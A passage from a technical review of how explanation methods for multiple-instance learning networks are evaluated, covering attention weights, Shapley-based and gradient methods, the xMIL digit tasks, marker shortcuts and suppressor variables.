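The methods rank differently under the two metrics. Random LIME ranks first on SIVAL by AOPC-R but fourth by NDCG@n, and MILLI ranks first on the four-class digits by NDCG@n but not by AOPC-R.

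AOPC-R may also understate how well attention works. On the attention networks, the weights scored 0.002 on the four-class digits, no better than a random order, while Single scored 0.164. Early and colleagues averaged AOPC-R over all four classes, whose probabilities add up to 1 before and after each removal, so any fall for one class is matched by rises for the others. An explanation that ranks the instances in the same order for every class, as attention does, therefore has an average AOPC of zero however good the order is, and the score can't show whether attention found the instances behind the predicted class.

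Hense and colleagues object that earlier methods for explaining bag networks, including those that run the network on modified bags, either handle only small bags or do not account for interactions. The comparison supports this. Single scales to whole slides but misses interactions, while MILLI finds interactions but needs computation that grows steeply with bag size.

### Removing instances in groups

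Removing whole groups of instances is one way to use fewer model runs. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo, 2024) describes HIPPO, a method in which the user modifies a slide's patches to create a counterfactual slide and compares the model's predictions for the two slides. The paper also reports that attention networks trained to detect breast cancer metastases may overlook small tumours, and that attention maps often highlight regions with no direct influence on the prediction.

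The hierarchical method of Teneggi and colleagues, *h-Shap*, chooses the groups automatically, by repeatedly dividing the input and discarding the parts whose Shapley value is no higher than a threshold. This is safe under the standard rule because if a group of instances contains nothing positive, neither does any part of it. Each division into γ parts takes 2^γ runs. With k key instances among n, the method needs at most

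2^γ · k · log_γ(n)

runs. For a slide of 16,384 patches with ten key ones, halving the groups each time (γ = 2) takes at most 4 × 10 × 14 = 560 runs, compared with 16,384 for Single. The saving depends on the witness rate. In a bag of 256 instances of which half are key, the limit is 4,096 runs, 16 times what Single needs.

Teneggi and colleagues tested the method on images rather than bags, so they had to fill the removed areas with the average of the training images. One test used pictures of coloured shapes that were positive if they contained a cross. The others used blood smears with malaria parasites and street scenes with green traffic lights. In every test, h-Shap found the relevant areas more accurately than other methods based on Shapley values, and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients, was faster, but it was less accurate.

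The method fails when the parts become too small to recognise, as happened on the blood smears, where squares of 5 × 5 pixels showed too little of a cell. It would also fail under the AND rule. If a split puts a bag's only three in one half and its only nine in the other, each half gets a Shapley value of ½, so the method continues with both. But no subset of either half is positive, so the next round gives every part zero and the method drops the two digits that make the bag positive.

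### Nested bags

Some data consists of bags inside bags. For example, a scan of a home network might record a device as a list of services and a list of descriptions, with several fields in each. *Learning and Interpreting Multi-Multi-Instance Learning Networks* (2018) interprets networks for such data by reconstructing hidden labels for the instances and the inner bags, but this works only for networks of that design.

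In *Explaining Classifiers Trained on Raw Hierarchical Multiple-Instance Data*, Pevný, Lisý and colleagues (2022) looked instead for the smallest part of a record that the network still assigns to the same class. *ReaMIL* similarly measures the smallest number of patches from a slide that is enough for a diagnosis. Pevný and colleagues' networks have learned substitutes for missing parts, so incomplete records are less of a problem for them than a bag of one instance is for an ordinary network.

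Their search first ranks the parts of the record. The best ranking used *Banzhaf values*, estimated by running the network on 200 random subsets of the parts. A part's estimated value is the network's average output with it minus the average output without it. When each part is as likely to be included as left out, these are the same values that the linear fit assigned to the eights and nines. The search then adds parts in order of rank until the network reaches 90% of its confidence on the full record, and tries removing each added part. A faster version works level by level, choosing among the large branches before searching inside them.

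To create a test with a known answer, they planted patterns of up to five fields in artificial records that had the statistics of three real datasets. A record was positive if it contained at least one complete pattern. This rule combines the standard rule with the AND rule. They graded each explanation by its number of excess fields, those not part of a planted pattern.

The level-by-level search with Banzhaf values left 0.22 excess fields on average, and 0.09 after a step that removed unnecessary parts. GNN Explainer, an existing method for graph networks, left 35.9, or 2.4 after tuning. The removal step mattered more than the ranking. Adding parts in random order and ignoring the structure of the record left 22 excess fields, but the removal step cut this to 0.15.

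Pevný and colleagues also explained a network that separated malware from clean programs, using reports that averaged about 99,000 parts. The level-by-level search needed 595 runs and 101 seconds per report, and its explanations had 1.3 fields on average. Often the single field was the time the analysis started, because the malware and clean programs came from different periods and the network had learned to tell them apart by date. The researchers then normalised all the time fields and retrained the network.

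## Importance with a sign and a context

A key label records that an instance matters, but not in which direction. Suppose a network uses a tissue slide to predict how long a patient will live. A strong immune response points to longer survival and an aggressive tumour pattern to shorter survival, so one slide can contain evidence for both. If a benchmark marked both kinds of patch as key, an explanation could confuse them and still get a perfect score.

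Other instances matter only in combination. Besides the survival example, Hense and colleagues mention gene mutations that may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, so a network may have to consider all three together. A fixed label for each patch cannot express this dependence. Early and colleagues had already counted opposing instances as −1 in their metric. Hense and colleagues went further and built signed, context-dependent importance into their definition of the learning problem.

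### The evidence function

Their framework, xMIL, assumes that two functions exist. The *aggregation function* maps a bag to its label, and the framework makes no assumption about how the instances determine that label. The *evidence function* E takes a bag X, its label y and one of its instances xₖ, and returns an evidence score:

εₖ = E(X, y, xₖ)

The score measures the instance's impact on the label, and it has three properties.

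1. *Context sensitivity.* The score of an instance may depend on the other instances in the bag.
2. *Sign.* A positive score means that the instance supports the label, a negative score that it counts against it, and zero that it is irrelevant.
3. *Order.* Of two supporting instances, the one with the higher score has the greater positive impact. Of two opposing instances, the one with the lower score has the greater negative impact.

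Under the standard rule, the ordinary instance labels of 0 and 1 satisfy these conditions. For other rules, the conditions leave a lot open because they do not define "impact". Hense and colleagues acknowledge that impact is hard to quantify and that the evidence function is often unknown in practice. A benchmark designer therefore has to choose a meaning for "impact", such as membership, necessity or the Shapley value.

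### Three digit tasks

The designer can write down the evidence scores for digits. Hense and colleagues did this for three tasks, with a separate set of scores for each class that an explanation might target. 4-Bags uses the label rule of the four-class digit bags, and the other two tasks are new. Any digit not listed in the table scores 0.

| Task | Label rule | Evidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | class 1: an eight but no nine; class 2: a nine but no eight; class 3: both; class 0: neither | eight: +1 for classes 1 and 3, −1 for 0 and 2; nine: +1 for classes 2 and 3, −1 for 0 and 1 |
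| Pos-Neg | class 1 if the bag has more different digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}; otherwise class 0 | 4, 6, 8: +1 for class 1, −1 for class 0; 5, 7, 9: the reverse |
| Adjacent Pairs | class 1 if the bag has two consecutive digits from 0 to 4; otherwise class 0 | a digit from 0 to 4 with a neighbour in the bag: +1 for class 1, −1 for class 0 |

Pos-Neg counts each distinct digit once. A bag with three fours and one five counts as having one positive digit and one negative digit, so it belongs to class 0.

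In Adjacent Pairs, for example, a bag with a one, a three, two fours, a seven and a nine belongs to class 1 because three and four are consecutive.

| Digit | Neighbour in the bag | Score for class 1 | Score for class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (needs a 0 or a 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (twice) | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | outside the range | 0 | 0 |

If a two replaces the seven, the one gains a neighbour and scores +1 for class 1, although its own image has not changed. An explanation that ignores context can't reflect this change. If it ranks all the low digits above the high ones, with the one at the top, its average precision for class 1 is 1 in the new bag, where every low digit counts towards class 1, but only 0.64 in the original bag, about what a random order would get.

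The three tasks test only part of the definition. The evidence scores depend on the rest of the bag only in Adjacent Pairs. In the other two tasks, a lookup table with one entry for each digit and class would reproduce the ground truth exactly. Only Pos-Neg has bags with evidence against their own label, such as a class 1 bag with a four, a six and a five. In 4-Bags and Adjacent Pairs, negative evidence appears only for classes other than the bag's own. In 4-Bags, for example, a class 1 bag contains no nine, and nothing counts against class 3.

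To make a bag, Hense and colleagues included each of the ten digits with a probability of one half, then drew 30 images from the chosen digits. A fixed image network had already turned every image into 512 numbers. Each task had 2,000 bags for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and they repeated each training run 30 times. A bag that contains any eights has six on average, so key instances are more common than in the four-class bags of Early and colleagues.

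### Tracing the output back to the instances

Hense and colleagues compared attention weights and Single, which runs the network on one instance at a time, with three methods that use the network's internal calculations. All three can give an instance a positive score for one class and a negative score for another.

*Gradient×Input* multiplies each number in an instance by the steepness with which the output rises as that number grows, and adds up the products:

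φₖ = Σ xₖd · ∂F/∂xₖd, summed over d

Here xₖd is the d-th number that describes instance k, and F is the network's output for the class in question. The gradient measures only how the output responds to small changes in the bag, so it can miss the importance of redundant instances. Suppose two key instances each have a single feature equal to 1, and the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂). The sum is 2, so a small change in either feature leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, and so are both scores. One Removed fails on redundant instances for the same reason.

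*Integrated Gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. It starts from a bag whose features are all zero and scales them up to their real values:

φₖ = Σ xₖd · ∫ ∂F(αX)/∂xₖd dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the example, the output rises over the first half of the path and stays flat over the second. The average gradient is therefore ½ for each feature, so each instance gets ½, the same as its Shapley value under the standard rule. However, the network has to process bags of half-strength features, which were absent from its training data.

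*Layer-wise relevance propagation* treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network. It starts with the output for one class and moves back a layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₘ qₘⱼ) · rⱼ

where qᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. The total stays the same from layer to layer. When the calculation reaches the instances, adding up the relevance of an instance's features gives its explanation score.

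Different types of layer need different rules for qᵢⱼ. For attention, Hense and colleagues use a rule from earlier work on transformers that treats the attention weights as constants. With attention pooling, the relevance of position d in the encoding of instance k is

R(hₖd) = (aₖhₖd / Σⱼ aⱼhⱼd) · R(z_d)

so an instance that supplies 30% of a pooled value receives 30% of its relevance. If the classifier is linear, with an output of w · z, the rule reduces to

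φₖ = aₖ(w · hₖ)

The attention weight gives the size of an instance's contribution, and the classifier gives its direction. Suppose three instances have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their encodings on their own would give outputs of 4, −3 and 0. Their relevance scores are 2, −0.9 and 0, which add up to the network's output of 1.1. The attention weights alone would make the second instance look fairly important without showing that it counts against the class.

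Treating the weights as constants also ignores that the third instance lowers the output by taking weight from the other two. If it were removed from the bag, they would share its weight and the output would rise to about 1.4. A gradient captures this effect. For a linear classifier, Chraki and colleagues derive that raising the raw attention score of instance k changes the output at the rate aₖ(sₖ − s̄), where sₖ is the output for that instance alone and s̄ is the output for the bag. For the third instance this is 0.2 × (0 − 1.1), or −0.22. Relevance propagation gives it a score of exactly 0, which agrees better with the label rule but less well with what the network does.

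### Networks that add up their instances

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, one can build it so that its output is a sum of instance scores. In 2022, Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, proposed doing this by changing the order of two operations. An ordinary attention network adds up the weighted encodings and then classifies the result, while an additive network classifies each weighted encoding and then adds up the results:

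ordinary: F(X) = g(Σ aₖhₖ)

additive: F(X) = Σ g(aₖhₖ)

The explanation is the term g(aₖhₖ), which contains one number for each class. A positive number raises the class's score and a negative one lowers it. This addresses two of Javed and colleagues' complaints about attention weights, that they have no sign and don't show which class they concern. For example, a patch of harmless tissue that looks like cancer may get a high attention weight because it helps the network rule cancer out.

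Javed and colleagues also state that the scores are proportional to Shapley values. This is true if the attention weights stay fixed when instances leave the bag, because each instance then adds the same amount to any bag. But a network normally recalculates these weights. For example, if g is linear and two instances have equal raw attention scores and outputs of 1 and 0 on their own, their additive scores are 0.5 and 0. With recalculated weights and an output of 0 for an empty bag, their Shapley values are 0.75 and −0.25, because adding the second instance halves the weight of the first.

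The sum also restricts what the network can learn. A three can't contribute more because a two is present, except through the division that makes the attention weights add up to 1. Javed and colleagues mention reduced expressivity as a limitation, but had found no practical example of it. On three collections of tissue slides, additive attention networks had AUCs of 0.846, 0.941 and 0.983, against 0.750, 0.946 and 0.978 for ordinary ones. (They gave no error bars, so the two smaller differences mean little.)

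In Hense and colleagues' tests on the digit tasks, the additive network's AUROC was 0.98 on 4-Bags, 0.89 on Pos-Neg and 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs. The ordinary attention network reached 1.00, 0.97 and 0.88. The additive network's shortfall was largest on Adjacent Pairs, where digits matter only in pairs.

### What the digits showed

The table gives the results for networks that use attention pooling and for TransMIL, a transformer that lets instances exchange information before it combines them. For TransMIL, "attention" means *rollout*, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. The metric is AUPRC-2, the average of the grades for supporting and opposing evidence.

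| Method | 4-Bags, attention pooling | Pos-Neg, attention pooling | Adjacent Pairs, attention pooling | 4-Bags, TransMIL | Pos-Neg, TransMIL | Adjacent Pairs, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Single | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
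| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Relevance propagation came first in five of the six columns. The exception was Pos-Neg with attention pooling, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.93 and relevance propagation 0.91. The gap is small, but the standard deviations over the 30 runs were 0.01 or less, so it is probably not due to chance.

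For attention pooling, the choice between these two methods hardly matters. On Adjacent Pairs they differ by 0.02, less than the spread between runs of either one. For TransMIL, they differ by about 0.1 on all three tasks, and Gradient×Input does little better than chance.

The additive network's own scores reached 0.79, 0.68 and 0.71 on the three tasks. Relevance propagation did better on both other networks. That comparison mixes the quality of the explanations with the accuracy of the networks, because an explanation of a network that makes more mistakes will tend to match the label rule less well, even if it describes the network accurately.

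Single's results are the most surprising, because it scores each instance on its own yet was within 0.05 of relevance propagation in every column. Hense and colleagues say it did worse on 4-Bags and Adjacent Pairs because it gives a digit the same score whatever else is in the bag. This can't be the reason on 4-Bags, where the ground truth also gives a digit the same score in every bag. A more likely reason, which also limited Single in the tests by Early and colleagues, is that an eight alone points to class 1 and not to class 3.

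The explanation of Hense and colleagues does apply to Adjacent Pairs, but it leaves open why Single scored above chance there. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would put every digit presented alone in class 0, so Single could do no better than chance, which is 0.54. It scored 0.73 and 0.77. The networks probably respond to low digits even without a neighbour, and the way the bags were made makes these digits useful for predicting the class. About 59% of all bags belong to class 1, compared with about 81% of bags with a three. Ignoring context also rarely leads to a mistake, because about 87% of the distinct low digits in class 1 bags do have a neighbour. Methods that ignore context can therefore score fairly well on the only task that tests sensitivity to it.

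### An eight without a nine

The scores also depend on whether the ground truth is right, and one of its entries is open to challenge. In 4-Bags, an eight gets +1 for class 3 ("both an eight and a nine") even if the bag contains no nine. Consider a bag with one eight and no nine, and compare the evidence scores with the Shapley values that follow from the label rule:

| Class | Evidence score of the eight | Shapley value of the eight |
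|---|---|---|
| 0: neither | −1 | −1 |
| 1: eight only | +1 | +1 |
| 2: nine only | −1 | 0 |
| 3: both | +1 | 0 |

No part of this bag belongs to class 2 or class 3, so the eight can't change anything for those classes. An explanation that gives the eight zero for class 3 would be correct by the label rule, but the metric would penalise it for not ranking the eight above the irrelevant digits. When a bag contains both digits, the Shapley values have the same sign as the evidence scores for every class. So the disagreement affects half of the classes in bags of class 1 or 2, which is a third of the bag-class pairs that contain any evidence.

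The +1 has a reasonable defence. For someone who knows only that a bag contains an eight, the probability of class 3 rises from one quarter to one half, because the bag is as likely as not to contain a nine too. The probability of class 1 rises by the same amount, and classes 0 and 2 become impossible. These changes have the same signs as the 4-Bags evidence scores. On this reading, evidence is what an observer can infer from part of the bag, so an eight is evidence for class 3 even if the bag turns out to contain no nine.

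But Adjacent Pairs doesn't follow this reading. Learning that a bag contains a four raises the probability of class 1 from about 59% to 69%, yet a four without a three scores 0. Both tasks have a class that requires two digits to occur together, but only the other task gives credit to a digit whose partner is missing. Either convention is defensible, but a method that applies one meaning of importance consistently will lose points on one of the two tasks.

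### What the metric asks of attention

Attention scores low largely because it gives each instance a single weight for all classes. Suppose a bag of 30 digits has six eights and no nines, and attention ranks the six eights first. For classes 1 and 3, the average precision is 1. For classes 0 and 2, the eights are opposing evidence and belong at the bottom, so the same ranking scores only 0.12. The average over the four classes is 0.56, close to attention's actual result of 0.53 on 4-Bags, so its weights may pick out the eights and nines almost perfectly.

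A method can do well on AUPRC-2 without negative scores, because the metric depends only on their order. Single, like attention, never gives negative scores, yet it got 0.87. It succeeds because it ranks the instances separately for each class, so opposing instances can fall below neutral ones. Attention would have to put neutral instances in the middle of its ranking, but nothing makes it do so, because a network needs to use both supporting and opposing evidence.

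Chraki and colleagues repeated two of the tasks in 2026 and graded supporting evidence separately. Their results, in percent, are for ordinary attention networks.

| Task | Explanation | Supporting evidence only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | Random | 30.6 | 31.2 |
| 4-Bags | Attention | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| 4-Bags | Single | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Random | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Adjacent Pairs | Attention | 76.9 | 61.5 |
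| Adjacent Pairs | Single | 78.5 | 78.5 |

On 4-Bags, Single leads attention by about 35 points when both supporting and opposing evidence count, but by only one point when opposing evidence is left out. The combined score is the average of the scores on the two kinds of evidence, so attention must have scored about 19 on opposing evidence, well below chance. Its weights were informative, but they ranked the opposing evidence in the reverse of the order the metric rewards.

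Chraki and colleagues also use the second attention layer of their own network as negative evidence. On 4-Bags, this network scored 89.7 for both kinds of evidence together, but for supporting evidence alone it scored no higher than ordinary attention. Its whole advantage on this task therefore comes from having a second set of weights to report.

Despite these figures, attention isn't a full explanation. Someone who wants to know why a network rejected a diagnosis needs the evidence against it, which attention can't identify. Javed and colleagues found a smaller advantage for signed scores in locating cancer in lymph node slides, a task for which attention can also be used. They compared the signed class scores and attention weights from a single additive network with a pathologist's outlines. The class scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42, and the attention weights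 0.36.

A fair comparison would therefore first grade every method on how well it identifies the instances that support the predicted class, since all of the methods can do this. A second test would cover signed and class-specific evidence, but only for methods meant to provide it. Attention could be included in the second test if one multiplied each attention weight by the classifier's output for that instance's encoding. With a linear classifier, this is the same as relevance propagation.

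The comparison should also include the best competing methods available. Hense and colleagues left out MILLI, which had done best on the four-class digits of Early and colleagues, because of its computing time on slides with up to 24,000 patches. That reason doesn't apply to digit bags, where MILLI needs about 180 runs of the network for each class if it uses 150 subsets. The results show that relevance propagation usually beats Single, but not that it beats a perturbation method designed for interactions.

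Additive networks need separate treatment because they are different networks, not different explanations of the same network. One could compare them with ordinary networks of equal accuracy, or apply relevance propagation to an additive network and check whether the resulting scores differ from the network's own.

None of the digit tasks tests the third property of the evidence function, the order among instances with the same sign. Every score is 1, 0 or −1, so all supporting digits tie. The label rule could supply an order. In the example bag for Adjacent Pairs, the single three has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each of the two fours has 1/6, so an explanation should rank the three first.

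## What a low or high score proves about an explanation

The label-based metrics compare an explanation with the label rule. But an explanation is supposed to describe a trained network, and a network can label bags correctly without following the rule. A benchmark designer knows the instance types in the data and usually assumes that what the network uses to reach its output matches them.

*Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) objects to the assumption, made by designers of such tests, that a network can't learn to use irrelevant objects. If a network does learn to use them, an explanation method can give an answer that looks correct but hides the network's mistake. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on explaining graph networks, compares collecting the true explanation of a prediction to asking the trained model what it was thinking.

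### Four cases

A network either relies on the key instances or it doesn't, and an explanation either points to them or it doesn't.

| | Explanation points to the key instances | Explanation points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Network relies on the key instances | high score, faithful | low score, unfaithful |
| Network relies on something else | high score, unfaithful | low score, faithful if it points to what the network uses |

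A high score shows that the explanation identified the key instances, but not that the network used them. A low score may mean that the explanation method failed, or that it correctly described a network that had learned something else. Deciding between these two possibilities requires more information about the network.

### A marker in every negative bag

Suppose that nines are positive under the standard rule, and that every negative bag in the data includes a blank image, while no positive bag does. The rules "positive if there is a nine" and "positive unless there is a blank image" then both label all the data correctly. The blank image is a *marker*, and since it is easier to recognise than a nine, a network may well learn to detect it instead.

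| Bag | Output of a network that looks for nines | Output of a network that looks for markers |
|---|---|---|
| nines, no marker | positive | positive |
| marker, no nines | negative | negative |
| neither | negative | positive |
| both | positive | negative |

The data contain only the kinds of bag in the top two rows, so both networks have perfect accuracy.

The marker network outputs "negative" for a bag with a marker, two nines and three other digits. Removing the marker changes the output to "positive", while removing any one of the digits changes nothing. A faithful explanation therefore gives all the importance to the marker and zero to the five digits. Each nine then ranks below the marker and ties with the three other digits, so the IAUC is 3/8, or 0.375. With signed scores for the positive class, the marker ranks last instead of first, and the IAUC is 0.625. An explanation that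 ranks the nines at the top has an IAUC of 1, although the network doesn't use them.

An ordinary positive bag contains no marker, so the network classifies it as positive by default and would do so even without the nines. A faithful explanation therefore assigns zero to every instance, which gives an IAUC of 0.5. The IAUC is undefined for ordinary negative bags, so the benchmark never scores an explanation on a bag that contains a marker.

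Attention weights can even get a perfect score on this network. The encoder could produce two numbers for each instance, one that flags markers and one that flags nines, with the classifier using only the marker number. In a positive bag, the pooled marker number is 0 whatever the weights are, so the attention layer can put nearly all the weight on the nines without affecting the output.

### Networks that learned to look for the marker

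In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) built data of this kind to test which networks learn the marker rule. They call their datasets "algorithmic unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on parts of a program.

In the test of the standard rule, each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Irrelevant instances have numbers centred on 0, while key instances have either a mean of 1 or a wider spread. A positive bag contains between one and four key instances. The marker's numbers are all close to −10, so it is very easy to recognise. During training, every negative bag contains a marker and no positive bag does. In the test bags this is reversed, so neither kind of test bag appeared in training. The network fails if its AUC is above 0.5 on the training bags and below 0.5 on the test bags, because it must then have learned a rule that tends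 to rank negative test bags above positive ones.

Raff and Holt also made two tests of an AND rule. One adds a marker in the same way. The other has no marker but raises the number of relevant instances in the negative bags from one or two in training to between 35 and 40 in the test.

| Network | Standard rule, training AUC | Standard rule, test AUC | AND with marker, test AUC | AND with changed counts, test AUC |
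|---|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

Under the standard rule, four networks labelled every training bag correctly and every test bag incorrectly. One of them uses the pooling layer from the attention network that most tests in this field examine. Raff and Holt count the Hopfield network as a fifth failure, but it never learned the training bags, so by their own criterion it didn't learn the wrong rule either.

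The two networks that passed were designed for the standard rule. The simpler one, mi-Net, scores each instance separately and uses the highest score as the score of the bag. Adding an instance can't lower the highest score, so a marker can never turn a positive bag negative. The similarly named MI-Net doesn't have this guarantee, because it combines the instances before it classifies them. A weighted average doesn't have it either, because a marker can shift the average in any direction.

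Taking the highest instance score gives a network this protection but also prevents it from expressing an AND rule, and mi-Net's test AUC on the AND data with a marker was zero. The marker didn't cause this, since Raff and Holt say that removing it from the test bags made no difference. The pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues learned this AND rule perfectly, although it had taken the shortcut under the standard rule. One possible reason is that the relevant instances vary much less in the AND data and are therefore easier to recognise. Whether a network takes a shortcut depends on the data as well as on the network's design.

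Raff and Holt designed the data with changed counts to catch networks that treat the two relevant types as one and merely count them. An explanation of such a network would point to both types and could get a perfect IAUC, even though the network had not learned that both are required. The test may exaggerate the problem, though. Its negative bags have at least 36 instances, while no training bag has more than 14, so some networks may have failed because of the unfamiliar size.

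Passing a test doesn't prove that a network follows the rule. SIL, an older method that ignores the standard rule by design, reached a test AUC of 0.998 on that rule's test. Raff and Holt therefore treat a failure as proof of a fault, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the network has none. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) reused the tests and reports that its own method was the only one with non-trivial accuracy on all three.

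These experiments tested predictions, not explanations. They show that popular networks can learn to rely on something being absent when the data make this easy, but they don't show that the networks do this on digit bags without a marker. An attacker could exploit a network that relies on absence by adding harmless content to a malicious program until the network no longer flags it.

### The same argument about graphs

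Researchers who explain graph networks have had the same dispute. Their usual benchmark hides a small pattern, such as five nodes in the shape of a house, in a random graph. The pattern determines the class, and an explanation scores well if it finds the pattern. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, warned that a good explanation can fail such a test. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, sums up the pitfalls they identified:

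- The network may detect the pattern of one class and use the other class as its default, so there is nothing to find in graphs of the default class.
- Part of a pattern may be enough for the network, so a faithful explanation leaves out the rest.
- A trivial ranking, such as one that picks a node's nearest neighbours, may score well without describing the network.
- The network may have learned the task badly, or its design may force it to process irrelevant parts of the graph.

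*DT+GNN* (2022) gives a clear example of a default class. Its network is built from decision trees, so a person can read the rule it learned. Given graphs that contain either a house or a cycle, the network learned to recognise houses and classified every other graph as containing a cycle. The explanations were right for houses and wrong for cycles. Similarly, no explanation can find evidence in a positive bag for the marker network's decision.

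An explanation can also match the planted pattern when it shouldn't. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) trained a network on graphs whose random part was correlated with the class, so the network could classify them without using the pattern. PGExplainer, a common explanation method, still highlighted mostly the pattern, much as it did for a network trained on unbiased graphs. It would therefore score well on a benchmark that compares explanations with the planted pattern, even though it missed the bias.

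This can happen even in a network that first selects part of the graph and then classifies only that part. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also has one green and one violet node. The selecting part of the network counts the red and blue nodes, then passes on the violet node if the graph is positive and the green node if it is not. The classifier predicts the label from that node's colour. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation is a single node that appears in every graph, so its presence gives no information about the class.

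Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of network to behave like this. On the coloured graphs, all three kept an accuracy of at least 99%, and their explanations matched the planned ones almost exactly. In another experiment, they trained networks to produce explanations very close to the human-defined ground truth while relying on attributes that the explanations left out. Because they trained the networks to do both, the high score and the unfaithfulness are certain.

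Faber and colleagues defend constructed data despite their warning. According to Chaszczewicz, they consider removal tests on real graphs worse because of the problems with redundant evidence and unusual inputs. They propose three constructed benchmarks that avoid the pitfalls, and none of the methods they tested did well on all three. Different methods have come out best on later benchmarks.

There is also some evidence that the two kinds of truth often coincide. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) graded explanations of graph networks both against known patterns and by whether the selected parts were necessary and sufficient for the network's output. The two sets of grades were strongly correlated on three datasets. We would expect this if the networks had learned the known patterns, so it is little evidence that the two kinds of truth coincide when a network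 has learned something else.

### Helpful variables that carry no signal

A marker misleads the network because it is correlated with the label. A *suppressor variable* has no correlation with the label at all, and yet a network needs it to predict well. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal example with a label Y and two measurements:

X₁ = Y − X₂, with X₂ independent of Y

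X₂ is noise that contaminates X₁. The sum X₁ + X₂ recovers the label Y exactly, so the best model weights the two measurements equally, even though X₂ alone carries no information about Y. A medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

In a second example, X₁ is the label (−1 or 1) plus noise, and X₂ is noise that is correlated with the noise in X₁. The best linear model has weights in the ratio

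w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the variances that Haufe and colleagues use in their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. A ranking by the size of the weights would put the uninformative variable first. The model is right to use it, however, because it raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%.

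Bags can contain suppressors too. For example, a scanner might brighten all the patches of a slide by a random amount, and each slide might include a patch of bare glass. The glass shows nothing about the disease, but the network can use its brightness to correct the other patches. The label rule gives the glass patch zero importance, but removing the patch may change the network's output. A faithful explanation would then mark the glass as important and get a lower score for doing so.

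Haufe and colleagues list methods that give importance to suppressors, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and the perturbation test itself. For Shapley values, the result may depend on how one defines the value of a subset. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that looking only at the highest-ranked features usually doesn't solve the problem.

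They see this as a fault in the methods rather than in the ground truth. They think an explanation should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label, because that is what people take "important" to mean. Someone using a network to discover the causes of a disease will learn nothing from the glass patch, and neither will a doctor looking for something to treat. Knowing the network's weights is not enough either, since the same weights that cancel noise in one dataset would add up independent evidence in another.

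This is the best argument for scoring explanations against the data, but it depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer deciding whether a new scanner will break the network needs to know about the glass patch. Haab and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether attention reflects how much signal each part of the data carries. Their score is therefore more useful to a biologist looking for informative cells than to an engineer checking the network.

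The association criterion also handles instance interactions poorly. Suppose an XOR rule makes a bag positive when it contains exactly one of two relevant types, and each type is present in half of the bags, independently of the other. Half of the bags with type 1 are then positive, which is the same share as among all bags, and the same holds for type 2. Neither type is associated with the label on its own, so the criterion, taken literally, would rule out any explanation that mentions either of them. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which analyses suppressors as a problem of causal structure, also notes that combinations of variables can contain information that no single variable shows.

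### Evaluation without ground truth

To test whether an explanation is true of the network, one could drop the label rule. Zhang and colleagues proposed four criteria that do not use it. The criteria are how closely an explanation matches estimated Shapley values of the network's output, how much of the network's internal representation it leaves unexplained, whether it stays stable when parts of the image are masked, and whether it agrees with other methods. The comparison with Shapley values still uses a reference answer, but one calculated from the network instead of the data.

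In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) set out three principles for grading explanations on tabular data. A grade should be able to change with the input, it should be able to change with the model, and it should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The IAUC violates the second principle because it depends only on the explanation scores and the instance labels, so the same scores get the same grade whichever network they are supposed to explain.

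Rawal and colleagues propose a measure, AXE, that tests how well the features an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output by themselves, using only real data points. They report that AXE detects explanations designed to hide a model's use of protected attributes such as race.

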